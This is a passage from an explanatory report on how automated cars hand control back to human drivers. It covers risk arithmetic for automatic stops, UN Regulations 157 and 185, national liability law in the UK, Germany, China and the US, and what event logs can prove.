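| 1% | 1 in 99 | About 300 | 299 |
| 10% | 1 in 910 | About 2,700 | 29 |
| 100% | 1 in 5,000 | About 15,000 | None |

Both kinds of evidence use 95% confidence and allow no failures. Assuming the driver never responds requires about 50 times as many successful stops as assuming the driver fails to respond 1% of the time.

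Relying on the machine instead of a person is usually a good exchange, because a machine is easier to test. Engineers can run thousands of simulated stops overnight, cut the power at a chosen moment on a test track and repeat the same fault after a repair. Unlike a person, the car doesn't get better with practice or respond faster when it is being watched. Engineers can also combine evidence about individual parts, such as the failure rates of two brake systems, provided they allow for shared causes of failure.

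Trials of the machine have to match the conditions in which the car will operate, because fifteen thousand stops on a dry, straight road provide little evidence about stops in rain or on a bridge. Cao and colleagues also advise engineers to compare the information that the manoeuvre needs with what the sensors can still supply at that moment. The simulation must include drivers who approach from behind and react late, so the calculation still includes human behaviour, but that of other road users.

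According to their code, a Level 3 car's stopping strategy could be very simple if the design assumes a driver who can take over at any time. The code still recommends defining what the car will do if the driver doesn't take over, because of product liability. The risk calculation provides a stronger reason, which is that without a fallback, a small error in the assumed response rate can affect the remaining risk more than everything else in the design.

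Assuming that nobody responds is not always the cautious choice, however. Real drivers will take over most of the time, and some will do it badly. Suppose a manufacturer proves that only one stop in 5,000 ends in harm, but one takeover in 1,000 does. Its calculation gives a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If 99% of drivers take over, the actual risk is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times higher. For given values of h and f, the risk can't exceed:

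λ × the larger of h and f

The manufacturer can therefore leave the response rate out of its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The safety case still has to cover how well people take over, so the manufacturer has to test whether their driving is at least as safe as the automatic stop it interrupts.

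## Meeting approval rules and settling who is responsible

A manufacturer's safety case has to satisfy whoever decides whether the car may go on sale. In countries that use United Nations rules, an approval authority examines each type of vehicle before it can go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. National law, not approval, determines who is to blame when someone misses a takeover request.

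| Rules | What the person must do | Evidence before sale | Who answers for a missed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Stay available and take over on request | Compliance with fixed limits, plus an audit and tests | National law decides |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) | The same, if the system needs a fallback user | A safety case, a safety management system and a plan for monitoring cars in use | National law decides |
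| UN Regulation 171 | Drive, and supervise the assistance throughout | Compliance with fixed limits on warnings and control, plus tests | Usually the driver |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Respond to a request, without having to watch the road | Government authorisation | The user loses criminal immunity when the time to respond runs out |
| German Road Traffic Act | Take over without delay on request, or when the need is obvious | Type approval | The driver if at fault, and the vehicle's keeper in any case |
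| US federal rules | No specific duty | The manufacturer's own certification | State law, often through the courts |

### The legal status of the 2026 rules

The United Nations makes vehicle rules under two treaties. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can get a car approved in one of them and sell it in the others. Under the 1998 agreement, countries agree on the technical content together, and each decides how to bring it into national law. The United States has joined only the 1998 agreement.

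In June 2026, the UN's vehicle rules forum voted for two closely matching texts on automated driving, Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will be considered adopted and take effect on the same day, around the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date, will not be bound by it then. Only the objection period began in July 2026, which some reports gave as the date of entry into force.

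### What a safety case has to prove

Regulation 157 contains numbers that an inspector can check, such as the 10-second wait before the car begins to stop, and the new rules contain fewer of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold.

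In its safety case, the manufacturer might claim that if nobody responds to a takeover request, the car can stop without unreasonable risk anywhere in its operational design domain. It would support this with an analysis of each kind of road, tests with parts disabled and simulations of the traffic behind. An inspector applying Regulation 157 can check that the car waited 10 seconds, while an assessor reading the safety case can also ask why 10 seconds was enough and what happens on a bridge with no shoulder.

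This suits the handover problem, because the right time budget depends on the road and on what the person is doing. It also makes the result depend more on the assessor, because two authorities could read the same evidence and disagree, whereas both can measure a braking rate of 4 m/s².

The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determined and applied that standard. A careful driver doesn't normally stop in a motorway lane, so designers can't tell from the benchmark alone how dangerous an automatic stop may be.

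Manufacturers must combine simulations with tests on tracks and public roads. Under the draft guidance, the people in these tests should resemble the expected users and not all be engineers. This would rule out relying entirely on test drivers like Google's. If the car crashes during testing, the manufacturer has to find the cause and, if the automation contributed, show what it has changed.

The guidance is weaker on how many people to test. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the explanation of tests on the fallback response once referred to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, but the drafters removed those references. A separate passage encourages manufacturers to justify their participant numbers with calculations. A manufacturer could therefore submit a perfect result from 20 drivers, and the assessor would have to recognize that such a small sample proves little.

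Another weakness, which the UK found in September 2026, is that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and some instructions match no requirement. The UN forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, which could be after the regulation takes effect.

### The fallback user in Regulation 185

Regulation 185 divides automated driving features into ADSF-1, which need a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle software company, explains that an ADSF-1 system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

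Under the readiness check in paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1, the user must be "suitably engaged", which the June text links to contact with the steering wheel and gaze on the area relevant to driving. The draft guidance divides that area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display, and says looking at one zone may be enough in some situations.

That makes the check fairly easy to pass. Few people in the UK government's simulator study checked their mirrors, so many of them might count as suitably engaged without knowing whether the next lane was clear. A manufacturer that expects its users to merge at roadworks should require them to look in the relevant mirror before its system hands over control.

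Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for changes in September and October 2026. They would require the user to be physically able to reach the controls and to have "demonstrated an appropriate response". Several of their other requests would add details that Regulation 157 already contains:

| Proposed addition to Regulation 185 | Existing rule in Regulation 157 |
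|---|---|
| A visual signal plus a sound or vibration, from the start of the handover to its end | The same combination |
| A stronger signal if the user does not re-engage within an expected time | A stronger signal within 4 seconds |
| Suspending entertainment that the car provides | The same |
| Ending the handover and stopping the car if the user is not engaged when the time runs out | A stopping manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request |
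| Reducing the system's control gradually, with the option to increase it again if the car becomes unsafe | Gradual reduction of steering permitted |

The fourth request matters most when the driver doesn't respond. AUTOCRYPT describes the automatic stop as an existing requirement, but the five sponsors wanted the text to explicitly require an ADSF-1 system to stop the car if there is too little time for a handover or if the handover can't be completed. Until the wording changes, a manufacturer should treat the stop as compulsory in both cases.

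The sponsors also pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins. They proposed that an advance notice, such as "prepare to drive in two minutes", should not count as the start. Without a common starting point, one company could measure its time budget from a quiet notice and another from the first alarm, and an assessor could not compare the two budgets.

None of these requests has been adopted. The working group for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

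Where the car should stop is also disputed. An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that ADSF-2 systems could meet a lower standard than ADSF-1 systems, which have a fallback user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed a correction requiring both classes to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. The drafters later dropped a different passage comparing the two classes because they had not fully explored how the automatic stops of each class would differ.

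### Reporting failed stops

Annex 3 of the regulation lists the events a manufacturer must report once its cars are on the road. The list includes failed stops, but not successful stops in unsafe places. SAE noted that manufacturers also don't have to report a conflict with other traffic during an otherwise successful stop.

In July 2026, the drafters extended the guidance to cars that don't reach a safe state in the way described in their safety case. They also removed its provisions on the choice of stopping place and left it to the next phase to decide what to do when that choice contributes to a collision.

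If 100 drivers slept through their takeover requests and all 100 cars stopped, 10 of them in a live lane, the rule on failed stops might produce no reports, because it covers failures of the machine. A regulator who wants to know how often people fail to respond would need the manufacturer's other monitoring data.

Manufacturers are also expected to watch for warning signs before a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested two possible signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The recordings came from people driving ordinary cars, so the measures may work differently just after an automated system has handed over control.

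### Supervised systems

Regulation 171 treats the person as the driver throughout, so the question of a fallback user does not arise. A driver who ignores a warning has neglected their own task, at least in law.

Holding the driver responsible becomes harder to defend as the car does more by itself. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, argued that under rules then in preparation, drivers would be responsible for a collision during a manoeuvre they had not made. ETSC, for which he works, has since objected that the newer rules let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. A manufacturer can sell such a car without proving that it can drive safely unsupervised, so it may find the supervised category attractive even for a system that does nearly as much of the driving as a Level 3 one.

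### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the fallback user the "user-in-charge". Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road so they can intervene. The safety principles used to authorise these cars must aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives. The company behind the system, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for the system's behaviour. The user still has other duties, such as having insurance.

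A takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, starts a transition period. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. If the user hasn't taken over by then, the car must deal safely with the situation, but the user still loses immunity.

If the user takes the wheel 2 seconds after the transition period ends, the car must still protect everyone during those 2 seconds, even though the user could by then be prosecuted. The Act therefore requires the car to be safe whether or not the user responds, while keeping a legal penalty for not responding.

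The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed most of this scheme in a joint 2022 report. They reasoned that people are poor at passively monitoring a machine, so a car that needs monitoring should not count as self-driving. They also thought a user should have to respond only to a clear demand, not to other signs that something was wrong. This duty is narrower than that of SAE's fallback user, who should also notice a burst tyre.

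The report also addressed people who intervene when they shouldn't. It compared three safety standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault crash, and the average driver. The average driver is the easiest standard to meet because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep.

Compensation is handled separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist does not have to prove whether the takeover request came too late or the user responded too slowly. The government plans to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027.

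### Germany

German law still treats the person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, this driver may turn away from the traffic and read emails on the car's screen, but Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act requires them to stay alert enough to take over.

The driver must take back control without undue delay after a request from the system. The same duty applies when the driver recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply.

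The second duty gives some protection against a system that fails to detect that it has reached its limits. If a tyre bursts and no alarm sounds, the driver can't just go on reading. But the duty can also lead to disputes after a crash about what was obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away. Someone reading an email would miss a lane closure that is obvious to anyone watching the road.

The Act sets no fixed time for "without undue delay". A court can take account of the traffic and the form of the request, so a driver who took 12 seconds may not have broken the law. But neither the driver nor the manufacturer knows the limit in advance, whereas the British transition period has a definite end.

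The registered keeper of the car, usually its owner, is liable to victims even if they were not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. If a defect caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

### China and the United States

China is writing its own, more detailed rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft global text, with provisions added to suit the national regulatory system. A manufacturer that has prepared a safety case for Europe may therefore have to pass further tests before selling the same system in China.

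In China, a national traffic law that would cover automated cars was still in draft in 2026, but Shenzhen has had local rules since 2022. Under those rules, if a car with a driver on board is at fault in a crash, the driver compensates the victims and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A driver who missed a badly designed takeover request would have to pay first and argue about the design afterwards.

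The United States has no federal approval procedure for a handover, so NHTSA usually has to act after cars are on the road. It sets standards for equipment and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, as it did over driver engagement in Tesla's Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public in January whether the draft global regulation was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with US standards and how it might affect innovation. The notice says that once the text is established, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so explains why in writing. The June vote therefore doesn't oblige an American carmaker to write a safety case.

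The US representative said her country was proud of the work, but NHTSA's next step was to seek comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. It began collecting them on 31 July 2026, with a deadline a year later. The possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, the human-machine interface and monitoring after sale. Takeovers would presumably fall under the human-machine interface.

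NHTSA is also reducing existing requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency asked in January which of its safety standards no longer served a meaningful purpose. A designer for the US market would be unwise to wait for a federal rule on how long a takeover request should last.

States decide who counts as the driver and how to divide the blame, and their rules differ. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami split the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, holding Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. The driver had been using Autopilot and was looking for a phone he had dropped. Requiring the driver to supervise therefore doesn't fully protect a manufacturer, even when the driver admits he wasn't watching.

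### Whether to blame the person who missed the request

The main argument for holding users responsible is that it gives them a reason to respond. Someone who faces no penalty might climb into the back seat or drink before setting off. According to the National Transport Commission's *How people will interact with an Automated Driving System*, Australian ministers have agreed to create a legal duty to respond to a takeover request and to keep applying the alcohol and drug rules to Level 3 users.

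The opposing argument is that a penalty can't change a response the person doesn't control. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article in a newsletter on automated vehicles, gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs. By the thousandth, its driver will have given up checking, and expecting an instant reaction is "asking those people to be superhuman". The article is about supervised cars. A Level 3 user has been told they need not watch, so they have an even better excuse before the car asks them to take over, but a weaker one after 10 seconds of alarms.

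The earlier risk formula helps to show how much an incentive could achieve. Suppose people fail to respond to 1% of requests, and that 0.6 percentage points of this come from choices that a penalty could influence, such as ignoring the alarm to finish a film. If the penalty halves those cases, non-response falls to 0.7%. With the other values from that example, the change in total risk depends on the fallback:

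| Design | Risk at 1% non-response | Risk at 0.7% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, no fallback | 1.01 × 10⁻³ per hour | 0.71 × 10⁻³ per hour | 30% |
| Request and fallback | 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 2.5% |

These values are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the automatic stop is fairly safe. Penalties are most useful for a car with no fallback, where the manufacturer has left everyone's safety to a person who may be asleep. Adding a fallback to that car would reduce the risk far more than any penalty.

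Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have proposed treating the software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and making the manufacturer liable for the software's negligence. A victim could then show that the car drove worse than a careful person would have, without having to find the defect in its software. Where a person and a computer share the driving, the person would be to blame only for failing to do what people can realistically do. After a takeover request, the person would have a reasonable time to regain control before any responsibility passed to them.

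Manufacturers can object that this makes them pay for users who abuse the system. The proposal partly answers this by still allowing blame for a person who could have responded and chose not to. Another objection is that product liability law already covers defective cars. It does, but proving a software defect can require experts so expensive that a claim over a minor injury is hardly worth bringing. A harder objection is that a "reasonable time" is uncertain. A fixed minimum would help if courts treated it as the least time a user must get, not as proof that everyone can respond that quickly.

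FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, also says that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It adds that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who supervise.

The best reason for blaming a user is that they chose, before the takeover request, not to be available. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes police chasing a Tesla along a German motorway while its driver sat reclined with eyes apparently closed. News coverage mentioned a steering-wheel weight, which can imitate a driver's hand and defeat the car's reminders. Someone who fits such a weight has chosen to be unavailable. The manufacturer could predict that a person would doze off after an hour with nothing to do, and a person who faints has done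 nothing wrong.

The law could penalise users for defeating the monitor, drinking or leaving the seat, and hold the manufacturer responsible for ordinary slowness and sleep. The manufacturer, unlike the user, can make slow responses less dangerous by improving the takeover request and the automatic stop.

### What recorded data can settle

The logs that Regulation 157 requires can settle some of these disputes. If they show that the system never issued a request, a manufacturer can't plausibly blame the user for ignoring one.

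They are less useful for measuring response times. With an error of up to a second in each timestamp, the interval between two events can be wrong by up to 2 seconds. Suppose the log shows a request at 14:03:10 and the driver's first input at 14:03:20:

shortest possible interval = 10 − 2 = 8 seconds

longest possible interval = 10 + 2 = 12 seconds

If the user's immunity ends after 10 seconds, this log can't show whether they were still protected. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by timing the events to a tenth of a second on one accurate clock.

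A log of control inputs can't show why a driver didn't respond, because a driver who has fainted and one who is watching a film both leave the steering wheel untouched. Images from the driver monitoring camera may distinguish them, but the software's classification of the driver can be wrong, as it was in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash. Saving some images around each missed takeover request is therefore better than saving only the software's classification, although this means storing pictures of people in their own cars.

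Keeping such records longer preserves evidence but reduces privacy. Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act requires a car to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover or a fault occurs. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Six months is long enough to investigate most complaints, but too short to compare an owner's first month with their twelfth, unless the manufacturer keeps anonymous totals.

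Some of the recording rules under Regulation 185 remain open. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed failed transitions to the fallback user among the reasons a car might stop itself, and raised questions about what the car should record and report afterwards. It would be most useful to log the cause of every automatic stop, the time since the takeover request, where the car stopped and how long it stayed there. Regulators could then measure how often people fail to respond, and courts would have better evidence than the memory of a driver who may have slept through the alarm.
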